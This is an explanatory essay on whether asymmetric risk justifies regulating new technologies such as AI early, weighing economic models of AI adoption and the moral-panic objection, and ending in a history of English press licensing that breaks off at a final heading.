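# Asymmetric risk as a reason to regulate new technology early, and the objection that past alarms were moral panics

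## The argument from asymmetric risk and the moral-panic objection

Lawmakers usually have to decide how to treat a new technology before anyone knows whether it will do serious harm. One well-known argument holds that if the technology might do large and lasting damage, and restricting it would sacrifice fairly little, the law should not wait for proof. Restricting a technology before anyone has proved its harm is called precautionary regulation. Critics reply that people have raised similar alarms about one new technology after another, and that many of the resulting laws rested on speculation or served somebody's interest. Both sides now make their case about artificial intelligence, but the dispute is much older.

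### Two ways to be wrong

A lawmaker deciding whether to restrict a new technology can make two mistakes: restricting one that would have been harmless (a false alarm) or failing to restrict one that turns out to be harmful (a missed harm). In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) calls these by their statistical names, type I and type II error, and also the mistaken red light and the mistaken green light.

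If regulators act on a false alarm, people lose the benefits of a useful technology that arrives later or not at all, while if regulators miss a real harm, people suffer that harm. The risk is asymmetric when one of these losses is much larger than the other or much harder to undo.

Write p for the probability that the technology is harmful, H for the size of the harm, e for the share of that harm the proposed rule would prevent, and C for the cost of delay. The losses are then:

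| | Technology is harmful (probability p) | Technology is harmless (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict | C, plus the harm that gets past the rule, (1 − e) × H | False alarm: C |
| Leave alone | Missed harm: H | No loss |

Suppose a technology has probability p of causing harm H, and restricting it would prevent a fraction e of that harm but would itself cause a certain loss, C. The expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × H with the restriction and p × H without it. The rule is therefore to restrict the technology if p × e × H is greater than C.

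Suppose the harm would be twenty times the cost of delay, so that C = 1 and H = 20. A rule that prevents all of the harm is worth adopting once p passes 5%. The argument is most persuasive here, because even a lawmaker who is 90% sure the technology is safe should restrict it. Now suppose the rule prevents only a tenth of the harm. It is then worth adopting only once p passes 50%, so the same lawmaker should not restrict the technology.

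So the argument needs four estimates, and large stakes do not settle it. If H rises to 1,000 but the rule stops only a thousandth of the harm, p would have to exceed 100% to justify the rule. This is easy to miss because a vivid account of what might go wrong describes H and perhaps p, but not whether the proposed law would help. Kaivanto argues similarly that we can estimate C, the cost of mistaken intervention, only for a particular intervention, so anyone who invokes precaution has to name the measure.

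Kaivanto's own model also has a third option, an amber light under which regulators wait and monitor. The choice depends on the ratio between the expected costs of the two mistakes, and on how well current science can tell a harmful technology from a harmless one. If the science cannot tell them apart, there is no amber zone. Regulators restrict the technology if the ratio is below one and allow it if the ratio is above one. If the science can tell them apart to some degree, a decision now is justified only when the ratio is far above or below one, and otherwise regulators wait and monitor. The value of waiting depends on what they can learn in the meantime and on irreversibility, meaning that a step cannot be undone, or only with great difficulty, once harm appears.

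### Three kinds of control

e and C depend heavily on the kind of law. Prior restraint forbids publication without official permission, rather than punishing it afterwards. Premarket approval forbids the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Under liability, courts decide who must pay for harm after it has happened.

The first two can stop harm before it occurs, but they delay every publisher or maker, including the many whose work is harmless. Liability lets the harmless ones go ahead, and it still prevents some harm because people who expect to pay for damage take more care. It works badly when the victim cannot trace the cause, when the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay, or when money cannot repair the damage.

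Liability also has the advantage of already existing. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) puts great weight on general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and defamation, which apply whatever technology someone uses. Robbery is the same wrong whether the robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. The case for a new rule should therefore count only the harm it would prevent beyond what general law already prevents, which may be small where existing law works well.

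### The precautionary principle

The official wording of the case for early action comes from environmental policy. The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s from worries about acid rain and pollution of the North Sea, and Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of it. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

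This is the weak form of the principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. It rules out the argument that p counts as zero until scientists have settled the matter, but it does not oblige anyone to regulate. A government can accept the principle and still do nothing because the damage would be minor or the measure would cost more than it saved. Kaivanto reads "cost-effective" as meaning that benefits exceed costs, and on that reading the weak principle is nearly equivalent to the rule p × e × H > C.

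The strong form requires the promoter of a technology to prove that it is safe. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and signed its standard text, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public". It drops the requirement that damage be serious or irreversible and doesn't mention cost. According to the Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, participants wanted these changes because they thought existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt, then left victims with the hard job of proving what had injured them. Their complaint was about liability,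 and the remedy they proposed looks a lot like premarket approval.

The Wingspread text leaves open how much proof is enough. Kaivanto quotes a later, "super-strong" version under which an activity stays banned "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires certainty, which is more than a criminal court requires for a conviction. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including inaction, while Sachs (2011) defends it as workable guidance for controlling chemicals.

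In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urged policymakers to reject the precautionary principle for AI and adopt an "innovation principle", under which speculative fears should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto considers this as extreme as super-strong precaution, but in the opposite direction. Super-strong precaution requires a technology's promoters to prove it safe, while the innovation principle requires its critics to prove it dangerous. When a technology is so new that nobody can prove either, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the four estimates are no longer discussed.

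The weak precautionary principle still uses probabilities but does not supply them. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics education site, concludes that experts disagree so widely about AI's promise and dangers that the principle "adds no certainty" to the weighing of risk against benefit. Some writers would respond by dropping probabilities altogether and choosing by maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

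### What a moral panic is

If lawmakers must estimate p and H under uncertainty, the source of the estimates matters a good deal. Critics charge that they come from frightened people, and borrow the term "moral panic" from sociology to describe the problem. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the British reaction to scuffles at seaside resorts between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Cohen described a sequence in which some group or condition emerges as a threat to society's values and the mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, accredited experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities develop or fall back on ways of coping. The group or condition then fades from view or gets worse. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to a threat, amplified by media and followed by calls for control.

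Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out the five criteria that the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda published in 1994:

- concern: a heightened level of worry about some group's behaviour, which polls, press coverage or lobbying can show;
- hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society, or in Cohen's phrase as "folk devils";
- consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious;
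- disproportion: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant;
- volatility: the panic erupts quickly and subsides quickly.

Not every scare about a technology meets these criteria. The second requires a villain, and a person who is nervous about riding in an elevator has none. In an introduction written thirty years after his book, Cohen declined to call the British alarm over "mad cow disease" a *moral* panic because it was mainly about a technical risk. People who call a scare about technology a moral panic often mean only that the public overreacted. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim that depends entirely on the fourth criterion.

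Calling an alarm a moral panic also does not mean that the danger was imaginary, as Cohen says explicitly in the same introduction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in the second edition of *Moral Panics*, give the example of methamphetamine. The drug is plainly harmful, but the American press exaggerated the danger by claiming that trying it produced "instant addiction". A real danger can therefore justify a law even when the alarm about it is exaggerated.

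Disproportion is therefore the hard part to establish, because calling a reaction excessive requires an estimate of the real risk. Sometimes one is available. Cohen imagines a country where records show about 200 false asylum claims a year. A newspaper there that describes a flood of bogus refugees is exaggerating, whatever one thinks about immigration. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, agrees that facts can settle such questions, but points out that the dispute is often about the size of a *potential* threat, which tends to be hard to resolve. Garland also describes how Philip Jenkins, after a decade of arguing that various social menaces were overblown, began a book meant to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet, looked at the evidence, and wrote to warn people about it instead.

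Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, tries to show that disproportion can be measured, using the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD more dangerous than the Vietnam War. A 1967 report that the drug damaged chromosomes spread across the country, and a careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Goode's signs of a panic include atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that reporters present as typical, and words like "plague" and "epidemic". These signs are useful for identifying bad reporting but are weaker evidence about the hazard, since journalists can also write badly about real dangers. The refutation also came four years after the report, though Goode thinks a reporter could have learned of the study's flaws in 1967 by telephoning an expert. That is reasonable for a drug that scientists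 could already test, but experts may not know the effects of a technology when those effects have not yet appeared.

Both those who say "restrict it now" and those who say "this is a panic" therefore need values for p and H.

### Wonder, fear, legislation

Dickinson turns Cohen's idea into a general argument about law, claiming that new technologies "provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation". The examples include the printing press, novels, comic books and elevators. Grady's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, divides the pattern into four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Grady places generative AI in the second stage and asks policymakers to put off any rules aimed at it until the panic has passed.

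The objection is weak if it means only that some past fears were silly, but much stronger as a claim about what causes fear. Suppose new technologies prompt wonder, then fear, then legislation, however dangerous they are, because people dislike change, newspapers profit from alarm, and established trades and governments want protection from newcomers. Then the public would have been just as frightened of a harmless technology, and a lawmaker can't treat its fear as evidence about p. Pointing to the stakes does not help either, because frightened people can attach an enormous H to anything. Grady collects nineteenth-century newspaper stories that blamed novels for murders and suicides. A lawmaker who believed those stories and applied the asymmetric-risk argument would have restricted fiction.

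Dickinson gives reasons to think that lawmakers also misjudge how much harm a rule will prevent and how much of a burden it will impose. They have to guess where a technology is going, and a rule is slow and difficult to revise once written, so it may prevent less harm than they hoped. It may also be more burdensome than they expected, because large firms help to shape the rules and can afford to comply with them. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

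The moral-panic objection is serious, and pointing to high stakes does not answer it. Still, the pattern of past alarms proves less than those who cite it want. Dickinson allows that new legislation is sometimes sensible and that the early fear of elevators had some genuine risk behind it. If so, justified alarms also pass through wonder, fear and legislation, and recognizing the sequence is not enough to determine whether an alarm is justified. Grady's version assumes its conclusion. In the last stage "the tech apocalypse never arrives", so a technology that did great damage could never complete the cycle, and the historical examples are books, recorded sound and film, none of which could poison or crush anybody. Judging the next warning by a run of false alarms requires knowing how often such alarms have turned out to be right.

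That is a question about history, and hindsight makes it harder. A restriction can be a reasonable bet on the evidence of its day and still turn out to be a false alarm, just as a driver who never crashes was not foolish to wear a seat belt. Anyone who offers a historical case for either side therefore has several things to establish:

- What did people fear, and did those who raised the alarm stand to gain from a restriction?
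- What could anyone have known at the time about the probability and size of the harm?
- What did the law do, and how much harm could it prevent that general law would not have prevented anyway?
- What did the restriction cost, and who paid?
- Who cites the case now, and for which side?

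## An economic model in which slow adoption is best

Under the rule p × e × H > C, a lawmaker decides once whether to restrict a technology or leave it alone. But a society can allow the technology in some parts of the economy but not others, and revise those limits as evidence comes in. How fast adoption should go then depends on what people learn along the way and whether they can still reverse adoption once they have learned it.

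Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, with generative AI in mind. In their model, adoption should start slowly and speed up later, and with fairly ordinary numbers it should take decades. This result is useful to advocates of early regulation because it doesn't rely on maximin or any special dislike of risk. But it relies on several other assumptions, and economists who changed them got different answers.

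### How the model works

The economy has many sectors, each using either an old, safe technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, so its advantage widens every year. It may also lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that halt production. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology does damage each year, and the damage grows as the technology improves.

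Only some sectors can go back to the old technology when disaster strikes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even if it became clear that the models harm learning.

A planner who cares about total output minus total damage decides when each sector should switch. The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic as time passes without one:

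dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, dμ/dt is the speed at which that probability changes, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is one. For example, if 20 of 100 possible futures contain a disaster that takes 20 years to arrive on average, between 12 and 13 of those disasters would happen within the first 20 years. If those years are quiet, about 7.4 of the bad futures remain alongside the 80 harmless ones, so the probability of disaster drops from 20% to 8.4%. After 40 quiet years it is 3.3%.

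The planner then compares each sector's potential damage with a threshold, L. A sector should use the new technology only if its damage is below L, where

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [ (α − r) / (μ × λ × η) − r / (ρ − g_O) ]

The remaining symbols are:

- α, how well the new technology suits the sector (when α is 1, the sector's output equals the technology's quality);
- r, the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, which falls as the new technology pulls ahead;
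- η, the probability that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back when disaster strikes;
- ρ, the discount rate, at which future output loses value compared with output today;
- g_N and g_O, the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.

Both L and a sector's damage are multiples of the new technology's quality.

In the formula, α − r is the extra output a sector gets this year by switching, and μ × λ × η is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. Dividing the first by the second gives the gain per unit of risk. The next term subtracts the old-technology output that a trapped sector would lose for good. The factor ρ − g_N appears because the damage lasts forever and grows at rate g_N, which makes its present value the first year's damage divided by ρ − g_N. When the two rates are close, even a small yearly damage adds up to a very large loss.

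Slow adoption is best in this model mainly because a sector that adopts the new technology may be unable to return to the old one. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. A sector that waits can still choose between the two technologies later, whereas adopting now could remove that choice. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value.

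Not every delay has this value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, repeats an older warning that an option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A legislature that would keep a ban whatever the evidence showed gains no option value from the delay.

### Forty years or sixty

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to allow for lesser misuses. Any disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Damages range evenly from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The two technologies start out equal in quality.

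They consider two growth rates for the new technology, 2.6% and 3.8%, taken from the lower and middle parts of a McKinsey forecast about AI and automation. With 2.6% growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. With 3.8% growth it should take almost 60. The threshold formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched by any date, provided that no disaster has happened:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
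| --- | --- | --- |
| First sector adopts | about year 18 | about year 9 |
| Adoption in year 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Adoption in year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Full adoption | about 40 years | almost 60 years |

In year 20 with slower growth, the old technology's quality is 88.7% of the new one's, and the chance of getting trapped is about 0.21% a year. The gain per unit of risk is 0.113 / 0.0021, or about 53.7. Subtracting 0.887 / 0.02, or 44.3, leaves 9.4. Multiplying by 0.014 gives 0.13, so L is 1.13. Since damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, only about 3% of sectors have damages below L.

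The long initial wait comes partly from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so these dates should not be taken as a timetable. If the new technology started out 20% better, the same formula would put adoption in year 20 at about 30% rather than 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on the modelling assumptions and should be interpreted with caution.

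### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

People begin adopting a technology sooner if it improves faster, because its advantage over the old technology builds up more quickly. But from around year 22, adoption of the slower-improving technology is ahead, as the second column of the table shows. This is surprising at first, because a technology that improves faster is worth more.

In the model, faster growth makes slower adoption optimal for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology suffers fast-growing losses. Second, when output will grow quickly for a very long time, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years of delay forfeit little of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, both the future benefits without a disaster and the losses from one become almost infinitely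 large, and optimal adoption falls to zero.

The first reason assumes that damage is proportional to quality. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman rework the model with damage that stays fixed as the technology improves. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker in general. They think many of the conjectured dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, since a better model can write more convincing lies. It is less clear for a harm like pupils losing the habit of writing their own essays, which a mediocre model can cause about as easily as a good one.

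Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The planner would eventually want to use the technology there even after a disaster, so delay only avoids temporary costs.

The result is also quite sensitive to the discount rate. Permanent damage has such a large present value because the 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate. With a 6% discount rate and everything else unchanged, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster-growing technology and about 31 years for the slower-growing one, which reverses the earlier order. Slow adoption is still best, but a lawmaker who told the public that faster progress calls for more delay would be relying on a particular view of how much the future matters.

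### What risk aversion adds

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 100 units of output is as bad as losing one unit for sure. This is a reasonable simplification for many economic losses but a strange one for human extinction, which Jones (2023) studies in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the paper's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone each year it is used, and society has to choose how long to use it.

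How long society should keep using the AI depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for more goods. Society should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% / 1%, or 10.

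How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. With a coefficient of 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
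| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

So two people who agree about the probability of harm and the size of the economic gains can still disagree about whether to accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the target ratio is 5. Americans have already passed that ratio, so society should stop at once, whatever its risk aversion. Jones admits that the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up". This makes the sensitivity more worrying, because nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

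Jones also finds an exception to the cautious answer, when AI would help people live longer. In a second model, AI poses a one-off risk of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should accept a risk of no more than 4.9% in return for 10% growth, but the limit rises to 29% if the AI would also halve the ordinary death rate. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption but a lot from living twice as long. An estimate of the harm from delay therefore has to include the lives the technology would have saved, which may matter far more than lost output.

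Neither of these models includes learning, so neither supports a temporary delay in the way that Acemoglu and Lensman's model does. They can be used to judge whether a known gamble is worth taking. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers spending money to improve the odds. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if society gives no weight to future generations.

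### Why firms adopt too early

So far a planner has made the decisions, but in a market firms make them. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm keeps all of the new technology's output but bears only part of the damage. The firm applies the same threshold L, but to its own losses rather than society's. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy, and would have no commercial reason to wait.

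In the paper's illustration, the damage a firm bears is the square root of the damage to society, with both measured as multiples of output. A sector that does damage worth four times its output therefore bears only twice its output. For the slower-growing technology, the formula then gives adoption in about 92% of sectors by year 30, when the best level is about 29%.

One remedy is a tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector:

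tax = μ × λ × η × (social damage − private damage) / (ρ − g_N)

The tax is a fraction of output when α is 1, and it makes the firm pay for the expected harm it would otherwise ignore. For the sector just described, the tax would begin at about 71% of output and fall to about 30% by year 20 if no disaster occurred. Unlike liability, the tax is due before any harm occurs. The timing matters because a tax imposed after a disaster could not release sectors already trapped.

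Regulators would need to know a great deal to set such taxes. A single tax rate would be easier to set, but it would slow all firms down without changing the order in which they adopt the technology. The firms with the least to lose privately would still go first, and they may do the most damage to everyone else. The alternative is to let sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and make the others wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, always beats no regulation as long as firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a tax is better still. They see a resemblance to the European Union's AI Act, which applies stricter rules to uses it classes as high risk.

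The sandbox is precautionary regulation with an end date. A regulator must still know roughly which sectors are dangerous. That requires much less knowledge than setting the right tax for each sector, but it may still be hard for a general-purpose technology.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a different reason to doubt that taxes would work. Developers disagree about how risky their systems are, and a regulator can't see what each of them believes, so it can't tell how a given tax will change their behaviour. The paper's proposal is closer to premarket approval than to taxation. Regulators would first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

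### When harm appears only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the new technology's safety just by waiting. The planner's belief depends on time and the arrival rate of disaster, but not on how many sectors use the technology. A society that left it unused for 40 years would therefore become as confident of its safety as one that used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the ground that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they say that early use might teach more.

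*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, focuses on how people discover a technology's harm. If they can discover the harm only by using the technology, which Gans calls learning by doing, they learn nothing about it by delaying. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without releasing the technology.

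Gans's model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to use AI, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). If the AI is harmful, that level of use is also the probability that the harm comes to light before the second period. Suppose there is initially a 40% chance that the AI is harmful, and half the economy adopts it. If no harm appears, that chance falls to 25%. With no adoption, it stays at 40% however long people wait.

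Suppose AI has a 40% chance of being harmful, the benefit of full adoption is 1 per period, the damage if AI is harmful is 3 per period, and second-period payoffs count 0.9 times as much as first-period ones. Adopting everywhere in the first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2, in that period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society keeps AI in the 60% of cases where it is safe and drops it in the rest, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.54. The total is +0.34, so a lawmaker who expects AI to do more harm than good should still try it.

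If adoption is irreversible, society finds out the truth but can do nothing with it. The second period is as bad a bet as the first and adds 0.9 × −0.2, or −0.18, for a total of −0.38. The table compares this with waiting:

| | Society can withdraw AI | Society cannot withdraw AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt everywhere now | +0.34 | −0.38 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wait while a laboratory finds out for certain | +0.54 | +0.54 |

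The best policy depends on the bottom two rows. If laboratory tests are perfect, waiting is best in both columns. If they provide no information, waiting is best only when AI would be impossible to withdraw. When adoption is reversible, waiting and adopting are equally good if a test would catch a real harm about 72% of the time. If it would catch harm less often, society does better by using the technology and watching what happens.

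With reversible adoption and these numbers, trying AI everywhere is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 49%. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft gives 90%, but it appears to contain an incorrect plus sign, and the sum it comes from gives 49%.) The size of the harm also matters. If the damage is 5 rather than 3, trying AI everywhere has a value of −0.46, even though society can withdraw it. Learning by doing therefore does not always justify releasing a dangerous technology to see what happens. It helps most when the harm is moderate, shows up quickly and stops once people stop using the technology.

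A partial trial can be worthwhile even when adoption is irreversible, if the probability of harm is low enough. At a 40% probability, even the best trial, which covers about 36% of the economy, is worth slightly less than doing nothing. At 35%, a trial covering about 46% of the economy has a value of +0.09, although adopting AI with no prospect of learning would have a negative value. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accordingly recommends small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, while the damage can still be limited.

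Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, goes further, saying that with real-world learning the precautionary argument "is turned on its head". That is right for the left-hand column of the table but too strong for the right-hand column, where adoption is irreversible. In that case, Gans finds that people who start out optimistic should slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman say, because they might discover a harm they can no longer undo.

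Which kind of learning applies depends on the technology. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, and mentions drugs and building codes. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short trial of AI in schools might raise a false alarm by showing students losing motivation but missing the new ways of learning that develop later. A test of a social media algorithm might miss harmful changes in behaviour that appear only once millions of people use it.

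Acemoglu and Lensman leave out another drawback of delay. In their model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a society that waits 20 years gets a much better product. If developers need customers to pay for improvements, delay slows improvement. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% in response to the mere prospect of stricter product liability law. The study covers only one industry, but it suggests that innovation can slow before a restriction takes effect.

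### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Real technologies probably involve both kinds of learning. Some harms appear only when many people use a product, and others only after enough time has passed, however many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a firm chooses how far to scale a technology up in each period and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and waiting produce information, but scaling up risks locking in a dangerous technology, and waiting delays the benefits.

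Regulation is difficult because the firm may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and may want to take bigger risks, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. The firm may go slower without penalty, and the cap changes as new evidence arrives.

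Their first theorem is that this cap gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however willing it is to take risks. On average, society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. A firm at the cap is doing what the regulator would have done, while a firm below it has given up some immediate gain, perhaps because it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason good enough to slow the firm down is also good enough for society.

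This only partly resembles maximin. The regulator plans for the worst case regarding the firm's knowledge and motives, but uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is dangerous. It therefore needs an estimate of p, and a bad estimate will lead it to set the cap badly.

The second theorem deals with the problem that a regulator may later want to abandon a rule it announces today, and a firm that expects this will behave differently from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when scale comes in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only one among policies with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. If the regulator instead rewarded firms for reaching the cap, some would press on despite bad news, and the regulator would then want to withdraw the reward.

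Both theorems require the assumption about firms' appetite for risk. It fits a company racing to dominate a market, but not one that could be liable for all of the harm from a product while earning only a fraction of its benefits, as might happen with a vaccine. Such a company would move too slowly, and a speed limit would not correct that.

Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace can also give people time to reduce the danger, through safety research or new institutions, and that their results still hold when they include this effect. This reason for delay is separate from learning and applies even if everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is, but it depends on somebody using the time for that work. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had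 learned a great deal from continued scaling. They leave open where a limit should be, who should set it, and how to monitor and enforce it.

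## The printing press, licensing and seditious libel in England

William Caxton set up England's first printing press in 1476. A century later the government was trying to approve every book before anyone could print it, and it continued, with interruptions, until 1695. Dickinson uses this system of prior restraint as the first example of wonder, then fear, then legislation. The people who ran it thought it prudent for an official to read a pamphlet before it was printed, because nobody could take it back once it had helped to start a rebellion.

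### Licensers and monopolists

Elizabeth I had made the English church Protestant in 1559, and writers attacked the settlement from both sides. Puritans thought it too Catholic, while Catholic exiles published their own English New Testament at Rheims in 1582. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, counts eleven royal proclamations against seditious, heretical or libellous works during Elizabeth's reign, seven of them between 1570 and 1583. The jurist William Lambarde drafted a plan for a licensing board of three churchmen, five lawyers and four others. John Whitgift, the Archbishop of Canterbury, suggested that he and the Bishop of London do the licensing alone, and Elizabeth preferred his plan.

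In June 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and senior judges, issued a decree on printing. It required the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London to see every work before publication. Nobody could run a press outside London, except at Oxford and Cambridge, and nobody could set up a new one until the number of printers had fallen to a level the two prelates thought fit. Searchers who found an illegal press could saw it up or melt it down, and then return the remains to its owner.

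The searchers came from the Stationers' Company, the London guild that ran the book trade, whose leading members had a commercial interest in limiting the number of printers. In 1577 London had close to 200 printers, but royal grants gave no more than ten men control of the most profitable books, including Bibles, almanacs and school grammars. The others complained that the monopolies were ruining them, and some printed the protected books anyway. Seven weeks before the decree, the Company petitioned the Privy Council to keep the monopolies. It warned that if every man could print, "heresies, treasons, and seditious Libelles shall be too often dispersed". Deazley sees this as the first time the stationers used the monarch's fears to protect their own trade.

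In July 1637 Star Chamber issued a stricter decree, which Rushworth reprints in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. It required judges to license law books, secaries of state to license history and politics, and the two prelates or the universities to license nearly everything else. Reprints needed a new licence. The court named twenty master printers and required each to post a bond of £300. Anyone else who ran a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the streets of London. The historian Cyprian Blagden, whom Deazley quotes in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, had no doubt that the Company promoted both decrees for its members' benefit, and that the government agreed because it expected better control of religious dissent.

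Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but within two years it was regulating the press itself. After the monarchy returned in 1660, a new Parliament modelled the Licensing Act of 1662 on the Star Chamber's 1637 decree.

### Why punishment seemed too late

England already punished people for treasonous and seditious writing, sometimes horribly. Dickinson, following Jacob Mchangama's history of free speech, says officials thought this was no longer enough because countless copies of a seditious pamphlet might be in circulation by the time they found it and arrested its author or printer. This is an argument from irreversibility. Wrongly licensing a dangerous book might lead to civil war, a far greater harm than losing a harmless book that was wrongly refused.

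Officials at the time made the case less neatly. The Star Chamber introduced its 1637 rules as "Prevention" of seditious books that had disturbed church and state. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), Charles II, whose father had lost a civil war and been executed, had his secretary of state tell the Commons that "the exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been "a great Occasion of the late Rebellion". The Licensing Act became law nine days later. Parliament declared in the preamble, reproduced in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, that there were "no surer meanes" of prevention than to limit the number of presses and regulate the trade.

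But licensing worked badly, and the officials in charge of it repeatedly said so. In 1585, when an earlier decree was in force, only 13% of the works that stationers entered in their register carried an official licenser's approval. In 1637 the Star Chamber called its previous decrees "defective". Roger L'Estrange, who became the government's Surveyor of the Press in 1663, complained that the printers and booksellers who were supposed to help him were undermining control. English readers could also get books from continental presses, which produced an average of 31 titles a year for them in the five years before 1621 and 59 in 1621.

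### The Commons lets licensing lapse

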